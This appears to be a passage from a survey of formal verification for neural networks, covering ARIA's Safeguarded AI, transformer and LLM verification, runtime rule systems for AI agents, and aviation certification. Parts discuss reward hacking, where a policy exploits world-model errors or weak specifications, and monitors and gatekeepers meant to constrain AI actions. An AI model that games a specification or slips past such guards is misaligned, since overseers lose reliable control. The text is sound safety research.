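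Andrew Dickson objected in an essay later that year that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst dangers lie in parts of the physical world that nobody can model well enough. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, researchers would need to predict what any sequence could do in a human body, which is far beyond current biology. A proof about the physical world also needs accurate measurements of the world's current state, and these go out of date. Dickson did not expect AI to solve the problem in time, because a system able to model the world that well would already be dangerous.

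Searching for a policy that passes the verifier can also favour policies that exploit errors in the world model. If the model wrongly gives white road markings more grip than asphalt, a search for the fastest policy with a valid proof will favour policies that brake late and on the markings. This is reward hacking, except that the error is in the world model rather than the reward.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, published a reply to Dickson and other critics in early 2025. She wrote that the guarantees hold relative to a model and were never meant to provide certainty about the world. A model can include its own uncertainty and rely on conservative assumptions, and engineers already depend on such models. The approach could also be useful in limited domains long before anyone could model the whole world.

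Her reply is convincing for an aircraft or a power grid, where engineers have decades of experience with cautious models. It is weaker for the DNA machine, because a model that allowed for every unknown biological effect would rule out nearly every sequence. A narrower rule, such as never making anything similar to a known pathogen, would be easier to prove but would not cover new pathogens.

### Safeguarded AI after its change of course

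By then Dalrymple was directing a programme to put these ideas into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, had launched it in 2024. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gave the programme's budget as £59 million and argued that existing techniques could not be relied on to make advanced AI safe. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

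In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, stopping the selection just before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general AI models would soon be able to do most of this work.

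Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to mathematical tools instead. Ammann writes that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The tools are for fleets of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs, and for the people who have to check the specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes eight new projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.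 Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

Learned controllers are still part of the plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work by Alessandro Abate on certifying AI agents, by Radu Calinescu on verifying systems that involve chance, and by Mirco Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates. Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a network keeps a power grid stable, and sees learned certificates as a promising alternative. She also describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, which is the Simplex design of the 1990s.

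The published reasons for the change do not include Dickson's objection. Still, the objection is weakest for software, because the code that a prover analyses is very nearly the code that runs. The problem of modelling the physical world will return when the programme moves on to power grids and medical devices.

### From controllers to chatbots

Constrained reinforcement learning was the easiest of these methods to transfer to language models, because it needs no model of the environment. In 2023 the Peking University group trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. Two networks trained on human judgements scored helpfulness and harm, so the limit was only as reliable as the network that scored harm.

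Proofs are much harder to transfer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point to the dot products in self-attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the results. Suppose both lists have 64 entries between −1 and 1. Intervals put the dot product between −64 and 64. If the lists are identical, every product is a square and the true minimum is 0, but the intervals don't record that the lists match.

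Researchers are therefore designing better approximations for these products. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose linear bounds with adjustable parameters. Their co-authors include Omri Isac, who added proof production to Marabou, and Barrett. In *ZonoGPT*, Duong and colleagues (2026) develop abstract domains for GPT-style networks.

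*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2. Researchers who study the inside of a network often observe something on a single input, and this method is meant to prove that it holds for every nearby input. Tests on the first of GPT-2's 12 layers covered 480 cases from five sample texts, and verification took about a second per sample. Further tests covered the second layer of GPT-2 and of a larger version. CROWN's linear bounds were tighter than intervals on small models but looser on GPT-2, so a technique that works on a small transformer may fail on a larger one.

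*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts only the part of a network that performs a particular task. An SMT solver then checks claims about this part, such as whether its behavior matches its explanation on a finite set of inputs. If the solver can't handle some operation, the researchers replace it with a simpler substitute and check separately that the two agree. Their direct proofs concern small networks that they designed to be easy for a solver, on short symbolic tasks.

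Even a successful proof may not cover what people care about. For language models, verifiers typically let the numbers that represent a word vary slightly, but that range may contain no other real word, and a paraphrase of the sentence can lie far outside it. Emanuele La Malfa and Marta Kwiatkowska argued in 2022 that the notion of robustness borrowed from images fits language badly, and that researchers should test whether a model preserves meaning.

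*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain. Each state is the text so far, and the network gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model checker can then compute, for example, the probability that a continuation is biased by some chosen measure. To keep the chain small enough to check, the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step. Even with two tokens per step, there are 1,024 possible texts after ten steps and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. The results are therefore exact only for short continuations of a given prompt, and only for a version of the model restricted to its most likely tokens.

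Sampling avoids this explosion. Gagandeep Singh, who led the development of DeepPoly, now heads a group that certifies language models statistically. In 2025 Chengxiao Wang, Isha Chaudhary and colleagues there modelled conversations as random walks through a graph of related questions. They sampled conversations and computed a confidence interval for the probability that the model gives a catastrophic answer, such as instructions for a weapon. For the worst model, the lower end of the interval was as high as 70%. The method works for models of any size, even if their weights are secret, but the interval applies only to conversations drawn at random from the chosen graph, and an attacker will not choose questions that way.

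### Rules for agents that use tools

Agents built on language models run commands, send messages and operate machines, and rules about such actions are easier to write than rules about text. In 2025 Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published AgentSpec, a language for writing these rules. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. A rule could require confirmation before an agent deletes any file outside its working folder.

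In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay. AgentSpec enforces the rules whatever the language model does, but the rules may be incomplete. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions.

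A rule that examines one action at a time can also intervene too late, like the one-step check in the icy corridor. The same group therefore developed Pro2Guard, which learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's earlier runs. During a new run, it computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if this exceeds a threshold. With low thresholds, it stopped up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks early, but it also kept the agent from completing some tasks. Pro2Guard resembles a probabilistic shield, but it learns its model from a limited set of runs, so the computed probability may be badly wrong if the agent meets a new kind of website or a new attack.

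### What changes when AI writes the proofs?

The effort that proofs require has long been a reason to rely on tests, but for software that effort is falling quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that each program met its specification. Models from 2025 succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny (a language that automates much of the proof), 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs), and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

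Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, carried out with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or almost 1.5 million per library. Nobody could read that much, but a proof checker can check it mechanically. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered formal verification often infeasible for machine learning in 2016, and his company is now using machine learning to make it feasible for software.

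Researchers who once verified networks are also moving in this direction. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several new ventures, including &Truth, which plans to prove AI-written software correct in Lean. Barrett is one of the people behind &Truth.

A neural network is harder to verify than a software library because it lacks the readable structure of code. Some networks may also have no short proof of safety for even a very capable prover to find. AI can still help by building better verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck, and by searching for certificates that are easy to check.

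The specification also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that these have become the bottleneck. Dalrymple hopes that training AI against a proof checker will reduce reward hacking, because a proof has to cover every case and a test covers only a few. But an AI trained this way could still exploit a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it.

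AI could also make some learned controllers unnecessary. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested in 2023 that developers use a network to discover how to do a task, then have AI extract the method and rewrite it as an ordinary program with a proof. This looks realistic for a braking rule or a collision table, but much less so for finding pedestrians in camera images, a task that still has no specification.

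## What evidence do aviation certifiers accept?

Verification researchers' standard benchmark comes from aviation, which has unusually explicit rules for approving software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. Both accept software developed according to DO-178C, guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 2011.

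### How ordinary flight software wins approval

DO-178C sets five levels of rigour according to the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, while Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects, such as a little extra work for the crew. Certifiers look at how the team built and checked the program. No level requires a measured failure rate, because testing can't practically confirm rates as low as critical systems need.

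Part of the evidence is traceability. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. If no test reaches a line, then a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may do something nobody asked for.

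At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program that brakes if an obstacle is near or the driver has pressed an emergency button needs only three tests: one with neither condition true, one with only the obstacle and one with only the button.

DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets engineers replace some of this testing with formal proof. According to Urban and Miné, the standard emphasizes sound methods. A proof about the source code counts for the machine code that flies only if the compilation is itself certified. Urban and Miné describe tools that avionics engineers use, or plan to use, together. Frama-C proves that individual C functions meet their contracts, and a solver completes 95% of the proof obligations automatically. Astrée checks programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors such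 as invalid memory access. CompCert compiles the C code and comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Frama-C's proofs assume that the program never uses an invalid pointer. Astrée checks this assumption, and CompCert carries both results over to the machine code.

### Two tests that cover every neuron

Structural coverage reveals almost nothing about a trained network. In the braking network from the first section, three extra neurons cancel the braking in a two-millimetre band at 15.005 metres. If the code computes each ReLU with an "if", one test at 10 metres and one at 40 metres together exercise both branches of every "if". The two tests achieve full coverage, even by the Level A rule, and both outputs are correct, but neither test is near the band where the braking fails.

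Traceability also fails for neural networks. Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that no weight or line of code in a network represents a design choice that can be traced to a specific requirement. Many requirements are now implicit in the training data, and engineers have to show that the data are complete.

Most of the certification process still works for a neural network. The program that multiplies the weights is ordinary software, so engineers can trace and test it as usual. It is harder to show that training added no unintended behaviour. Collins engineers concluded that they could not rely on coverage for this and could not yet rely on formal methods, so their *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) puts a monitor around the network.

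### The gaps NASA found in 2008

The FAA had not certified any controller that learns in flight, like the one on NASA's F-15, when Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, asked what stood in the way. Jacklin, of NASA's Ames Research Center, condensed DO-178B, the version then in force, into 25 items. He judged six of them harder to satisfy for a learning controller:

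- performance requirements
- software requirements
- the verification plan
- test cases
- data about the software's life cycle
- the overall plan for certification

He did not include traceability, which Cofer considers irrelevant for networks.

Engineers describe a conventional controller by its gain margin and phase margin, which show how far it is from becoming unstable. These measures have no meaning for a controller whose settings keep changing, which makes its requirements hard to state.

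The verification plan would have to show that the controller learns the right weights, and quickly enough. Jacklin explains why this is difficult even for one neuron with six weights. Finding the weights takes at least six independent examples, but two sensors on the same wing may supply nearly the same information. Once the controller's errors become small, it may start to fit its weights to sensor noise.

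A Lyapunov function can prove that a learning controller eventually settles, but not how quickly. The proof also depends on a model of the aircraft that may no longer be right after damage. Jacklin adds that few engineers understand such proofs, so a certification official may give them little credit. Backups are also a problem. DO-178B recommends running two differently built programs that should reach the same answer, but two learning controllers can take different routes to the same result, so a disagreement along the way wouldn't show that either one is faulty.

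Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin agreed that a team could write all the documents, but DO-178B had no measure of whether they were good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates would have to judge this without any earlier approval as a guide.

Researchers have since filled some of these gaps for networks with fixed weights. Verifiers can check numerical requirements on a network's output. Learned certificates make it easier to find Lyapunov functions, though they still require a model of the aircraft. NASA (2024) identified the evidence that would be needed to approve a learned component, but left open how much is enough at each level of criticality. Researchers still have no accepted way to show that a controller learning in flight will reach the right values in time. EASA's guidance covers only networks that engineers freeze before approval,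 which avoids the problem.

### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the steps that fail with learning assurance, which adds evidence about data and training to the usual evidence about code. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds neural networks for aircraft, in two projects that ended in 2021. Engineers often draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean added steps for data and training, which turned the V into a W. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) describes the work as preparation for certifying the first applications that assist a human.

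The process starts with the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the function has to work. For the braking car, this could be distances up to 200 metres, speeds up to 40 metres per second, and dry or wet roads in daylight. The team then has to provide several kinds of evidence:

- **Data:** the training and test data cover the whole domain and represent it fairly.
- **Training:** the network reaches its performance target, and the learning algorithm gives consistent results.
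- **Generalisation:** the network also works on inputs that lie between the training examples.
- **Stability:** small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output.
- **Robustness:** the network behaves acceptably near the edges of the domain and on abnormal inputs.

The last three definitions follow Cofer. What he calls stability is close to what verification researchers call local robustness.

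Verifiers are well suited to stability, but they can't show that the data represent the real world. The evidence for generalisation is usually statistical.

In 2022 EASA launched a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for data, generalisation and robustness. EASA chose three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones, and using cameras to inspect aircraft.

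### What ForMuLA proved about a bearing

Collins and EASA studied how proofs could contribute to learning assurance in a project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). They published the report in April 2023. Their network uses a window of recent sensor data to estimate how long a mechanical bearing can keep running before it fails (its remaining useful life). Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error has no immediate effect on a flight.

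Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how to write the requirements as formulas. Let f(x) be the estimate for sensor data x. Stability means that a small disturbance can't change the estimate by more than a set amount ε:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

Monotonicity means that signs of wear must not lengthen the estimate. In a simple version, x′ is the same as x except that a wear indicator is higher, and the network must satisfy

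f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Ideally, both formulas would hold for every possible x. But checking that would mean comparing two unknown inputs, which takes two copies of the network, over a region so large that many neurons are unstable. Kirov and colleagues instead fixed x at points from the test set. This makes f(x) a known number and turns each formula into an ordinary limit on the output near that point. They combined abstract interpretation with a simulation-based search for violations.

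This makes the problem manageable, but the proofs leave gaps between the test points. Suppose each proof lets 16 readings vary by 20% of their range in either direction. Each proof then covers 0.4¹⁶, or about 4 in 10 million, of the possible combinations of those readings, and 10,000 such proofs cover less than half a percent. Most of the other combinations may never occur in a real bearing, but we can't tell which ones from the proofs. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the question of how well the local properties can substitute for the global ones.

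Collins also turned the application into a benchmark, which Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe in *Benchmark*. It has been part of the verifier competition since 2022. Ladner and colleagues list three networks of different sizes. The robustness problems change 2 to 16 inputs by 5–40%, and the monotonicity problems shift readings by 5–20%. A third type, "if-then", requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. If-then properties don't depend on a test point, so they are closer to what an engineer would write as a requirement.

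EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet its guidance's key objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project used statistical methods for data quality. EASA also found that the tools must scale better to handle networks with many inputs. The project did not approve the bearing network for use in flight.

Collins also used Marabou to check a Boeing collision avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. According to Cofer, the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the analysis showed that the aircraft fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

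### The rules in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules, and it expected MLEAP's final report to provide crucial support for this. In 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, *Artificial Intelligence Trustworthiness*, for public comment, and in 2026 it proposed a third issue of the guidance. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (November 2026) still cites both documents as proposals. The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 and prefers to learn from individual applications before it sets general standards.

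The industry is writing its own document through a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, formed in 2019. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns that sets out what a standard for machine learning would need. SAE calls the planned document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met that date.

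Publication alone would not make the document binding. Jacklin notes that developers treated DO-178B as a requirement because the FAA had endorsed it and had not defined an alternative. The committee has limited the first edition to supervised learning with frozen networks, which includes a network trained to imitate a collision table but not one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Has anyone approved a learned controller?

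No certifier appears to have approved a trained network for a safety-critical role in a civil aircraft. The ACAS Xu standard still uses tables, and the well-known networks trained to approximate them remained a prototype. There is therefore no accepted example of how much evidence is enough, a gap Jacklin identified in 2008.

One way to get a first approval is to limit what the network can do. In a demonstration by Collins and Boeing, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a path around an intruder aircraft. A monitor predicted both flight paths and could switch to the backup if the network's plan was unsafe. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. With this design, a certifier can apply the strictest rules to the monitor and the backup, which are ordinary software, and accept weaker evidence for the network.

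Cofer suggests two other places to start. The first is Level D functions, where engineers could test the network as a black box because the rules at that level require nothing about unintended behaviour. The second is a small network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range. Such a network could qualify even for Level A if the team follows the full learning assurance process and uses a formal proof, a mathematical argument or extremely dense testing to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour.

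The ACAS Xu networks fit this second description. But Cofer points out that such functions don't strictly need machine learning, which only saves memory or computing time. For ACAS Xu, that advantage is smaller now that Boniol and colleagues have compressed the tables without changing any advice. Machine learning is most useful for interpreting camera images, but Cofer does not expect the complex networks this requires to meet the objectives yet.

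## Where do the two cultures disagree about what counts as assurance?

Formal methods researchers and machine learning researchers can disagree about what the same proof about a network is worth. Computer scientists began a similar dispute about ordinary programs in the 1970s, and most of the same arguments come up again when the program is a trained network.

### The quarrel over program proofs

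De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that a published proof is weak evidence by itself, because many published proofs are wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. Proofs about programs get none of this attention, because they are long and dull. De Millo and colleagues pictured a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification that nobody will read.

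They also objected that what people want from a program is informal and the specification is formal, so the step from one to the other can't itself be a formal proof. Their other objection was that real programs change all the time, and a proof about one version may not hold for a version that differs by a single line.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, says the paper it answered made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He complains that the paper compared sensible engineering without verification to a kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts defended.

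The complaint that proofs are unreadable matters much less for learned controllers. De Millo and colleagues ruled out fully automatic verifiers, but neural network verifiers are automatic, and some produce proofs that a small program can check. After retraining a small network, engineers can often rerun the verifier in minutes. Getting to the specification is still an informal step, and it is as much of a problem as ever. Forty years after De Millo and colleagues' paper, Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, was still asking who proves that the specification is correct.

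The 1979 paper also warned that designers who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its backups. Its example was Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected none. A car manufacturer could do the same by dropping the run-time monitor because the car's network was "verified". NASA's engineers, by contrast, built a limiter around the F-15's learning controller even though they had a stability proof for it.

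The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He reasoned that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and only observation can establish what it will do.

Ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that nobody serious was promising an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that programs cannot be verified. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step. The example also shows that a valid proof can be worthless.

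In the most useful reply, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise treats program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. Engineers prove something about a model, then rely on separate evidence that the model fits the real thing. Treating the two as the same is a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. That reason still holds for the arithmetic inside a neural network, but not for the pedestrians and weather a learned controller encounters.

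Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied the quarrel for his book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). According to a review by the software engineering researcher Alex Groce, he interviewed people as far apart as Edsger Dijkstra, who campaigned for proofs, and De Millo. MacKenzie's *Proof and the computer* (1996) distinguishes proof in logic, a chain of formal steps that a machine could check, from proof in mathematics, a rigorous argument that convinces other specialists.

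Disagreement over what counts as proof has led to a lawsuit. In the 1980s British defence researchers designed a microprocessor called VIPER, which its promoters advertised as proved correct. Avra Cohn of Cambridge, who had worked on the proof, objected that this claim went well beyond what she and others had verified. In 1991 a company licensed to exploit the chip sued the Ministry of Defence, but the company went out of business before a court could rule on what "proof" means. A controller sold as "verified" could cause the same kind of dispute, because the verification may cover only the network.

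### Is a partial property worth proving?

Some machine learning researchers want proofs but doubt the existing ones. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, expected that guarantees against attackers would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification". But they saw two weaknesses in proofs of local robustness. Such a proof covers only the region around one input, and nobody can list all the inputs a system will meet. The size and shape of that region are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers pick a small region because people agree that every image in it shows the same thing, but the full region where the label should stay the same is larger and has no simple shape.

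A year later, Goodfellow co-wrote a sharper criticism, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In it, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the security case for studying tiny changes to an input is much weaker than the case for studying other rules about what an attacker may do, because real attackers rarely have to keep a change invisible. In a talk the same year, Goodfellow (2018) said he prefers to define an adversarial example, a term he says he coined, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change.

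Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 9,700 of 10,000 test images, and a verifier proves that 9,000 of those correct answers are robust. An attacker who can stage any scene can copy one of the 300 images the detector gets wrong, and the 9,000 proofs do nothing to prevent this.

Formal methods researchers can answer that proofs of partial properties have always been their most successful product. Astrée proves only that a program has no run-time errors, and avionics engineers find that useful. Type checkers prove very little about a program, but they run every time somebody compiles it, and Groce thinks that they and other "lightweight" methods have answered some of De Millo and colleagues' objections.

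The answer is good for some properties of networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) divides network properties into three groups. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, concern the neighbourhood of known data points. Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, must hold for every input. Domain-specific properties depend on what the numbers mean. For example, an ACAS Xu network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, and doing so is a fault however well the network performs otherwise.

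Local robustness is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a network gives different labels to two images that look identical, at least one label is wrong, so every violation is a real mistake. But a network can be perfectly robust and still miss every pedestrian, for example by labeling every image "no pedestrian".

The 2025 paper has 11 authors, including Guy Katz of the Reluplex team and several other people who build verifiers. They deliberately write "properties" instead of "specifications", because they think a specification requires a general language for stating what one wants, and the field has no standard one. In VNN-LIB, the competition's format, the one-line formula for local robustness takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image of a digit.

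A specification should cover the inputs that the network will meet in use, but for most tasks no one can define that set, even with a better language. Researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples, so Goodfellow and Papernot's first objection applies again. David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, writes in his slides *Can machine learning ever be trustworthy* that the best anyone can hope for is to verify certain properties.

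### Does a guarantee about a model hold in the world?

Fetzer's argument can be partly tested by counting how often verified software fails. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to C compilers. They found bugs in every compiler they tried, including in the unverified parts of CompCert. But after about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translation by CompCert's verified part.

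Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against people who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof for all its functions, still test it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test the code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations that the proof leaves out, and how fast the kernel runs. They also test whether the kernel's interface is what they intended and whether it works with other software.

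CompCert is strong evidence for the value of proofs, but compilers are an easy case because they translate one precisely defined language into another. A controller acts on a physical system through sensors and motors, so a true theorem about it can fail to apply in more ways.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, show where these places are with a small example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, and the wind speed may shift by at most 1 unit per time step. A network reads the last two sensor values and corrects the steering. The proof that the car stays on the road has three parts:

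1. Any controller that meets a certain condition keeps the car on the road. If r is the latest reading, r′ the one before and c the correction, the condition is |c + 2r − r′| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The researchers proved this in Agda, a proof assistant.
2. The network doesn't work in metres. The software first turns each reading into a number between 0 and 1, by the formula (r + 4)/8. So the condition needs a translation into these scaled numbers, and a proof that the translation is right.
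3. The trained network meets the translated condition. Marabou checks this.

The second part is easy to overlook. Suppose a programmer changes the scaling in the car to (r + 5)/10 but nobody updates the proof. A reading of 3 metres then reaches the network as 0.8 instead of 0.875, and the network steers as if the car were only 2.4 metres from the centre. Marabou's result about the network is still true, but the car may leave the road. Daggitt and colleagues therefore built a tool in which engineers write the condition once, in metres, and a compiler produces the scaled version for both training and verification.

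Brian Hayes made a similar point about ordinary software in his 2002 *American Scientist* review of MacKenzie's book. He thought that lesser obstacles usually stop a proof long before philosophical ones matter.

Cordeiro and colleagues add that the program in the car may differ from the file that the verifier reads. The ONNX file format describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without any mathematics. The algorithm used for a given layer may also vary with the hardware. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% when the study included the whole path from camera noise through image processing to the network.

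Better tools can close these software gaps, but they can't establish that the real sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. Fetzer was right that only observation can establish that, but the proof is still useful because it reduces a question about every possible drive to a question about a sensor. This reduction is less useful when the list of assumptions is long or unknown, which was the core of Dickson's objection to Guaranteed Safe AI.

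### Worst cases or measured rates?

Goodfellow and Papernot separate two choices that people often run together, namely whether to test or to verify, and on which inputs.

| | Inputs that occur naturally | Any input, including an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Accuracy on a test set | Accuracy under known attacks |
| Verification | Bounds from statistical learning theory | Proof for every input in a region |

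Machine learning researchers have traditionally relied on testing with data like the training data. Theory also provides bounds on the error rate for new data of the same kind, but they are often so cautious that engineers ignore them. Goodfellow and Papernot think testing is enough for ordinary applications but not for security, because a test that finds n failures doesn't rule out more, and a defender needs an upper limit on the number. For example, a network that resists a quick attack may fail against a slower one.

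Papernot (2018) later included verification in the first of three research directions he thought most likely to bring progress. But he and Goodfellow had raised the possibility that no network will ever be both accurate and fully robust, in which case there would be nothing to verify.

Doubts about worst-case reasoning have also come from inside formal methods. The early view of Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, was that programming is "an exact science" whose results follow from the text of the program by pure deduction (quoted in Rapaport 2007, *Can Programs Be Verified?*). In a 1996 paper, he asked how software had become so reliable without proof. His answer included careful management, thorough testing and generous safety margins. De Millo and colleagues had already made a similar point, that engineers never use "reliable" to mean "perfect".

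Suppose a verifier has proved braking controller A safe in every state of the model, but the model omits an occasional delay in the brakes, and the car crashes once in 10,000 approaches. Controller B has a known counterexample, a narrow band of distances at which it doesn't brake, but it crashes once in 10 million approaches. Controller A is better when judged by the worst case in the model, even though B's measured crash rate is 1,000 times lower.

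Suppose somebody learns to fake a distance reading inside the band and does it on one approach in 1,000. Controller B crashes each time, so its crash rate rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times A's. Measured rates are the better guide when nobody is searching for the weak spot, but an attacker who starts looking can make them useless within a day. Engineers can reasonably rely on rates for most physical hazards, such as ice, but they also need an upper bound for a controller that strangers can reach through its camera or radio.

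### A component, a system or a process?

The verifier competition assesses fixed networks. Control researchers and most engineers care about the whole system. The ACAS Xu prototype supports their view, since networks with many proved properties still steered aircraft into near-collisions. Aviation certifiers look mainly at the process by which a team built the software.

Process-based assurance works best when the same process always gives much the same product, which is doubtful for neural networks. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that repeated the same training run on different platforms and got accuracies up to 2.9% apart. If that means 2.9 percentage points, then on a test set of 10,000 images, the most accurate network correctly classifies at least 290 that the least accurate one gets wrong. So evidence about how a team trained a network can't replace evidence about the trained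 network itself.

De Millo and colleagues would object to proofs about a particular network because, as they argued in 1979, the product keeps changing. Daggitt and colleagues partly answer this by dividing the argument into three parts. If engineers retrain the steering network, they have to repeat only the third part, which is automatic. If they change the tyres, they have to check the first part again but may be able to keep the network. The component proof is then valuable because it fits into a larger argument, though it may be worth very little on its own.

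This depends on having a condition that connects the parts. The steering network has such a condition, stated in metres, but a network that detects pedestrians does not, so its developers must rely instead on evidence about the data, the training and the test results. Cordeiro and colleagues would prefer a single programming language that covers everything from the convergence of training to the rounding of numbers. They concede that it would struggle to compete with existing tools, and for now they propose formal contracts between those tools.

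### How much is a failed proof worth?

De Millo and colleagues joked that an automatic verifier would only ever print "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program has some flaw. When a neural network verifier returns "unknown", however, the flaw may be in the verifier rather than the network.

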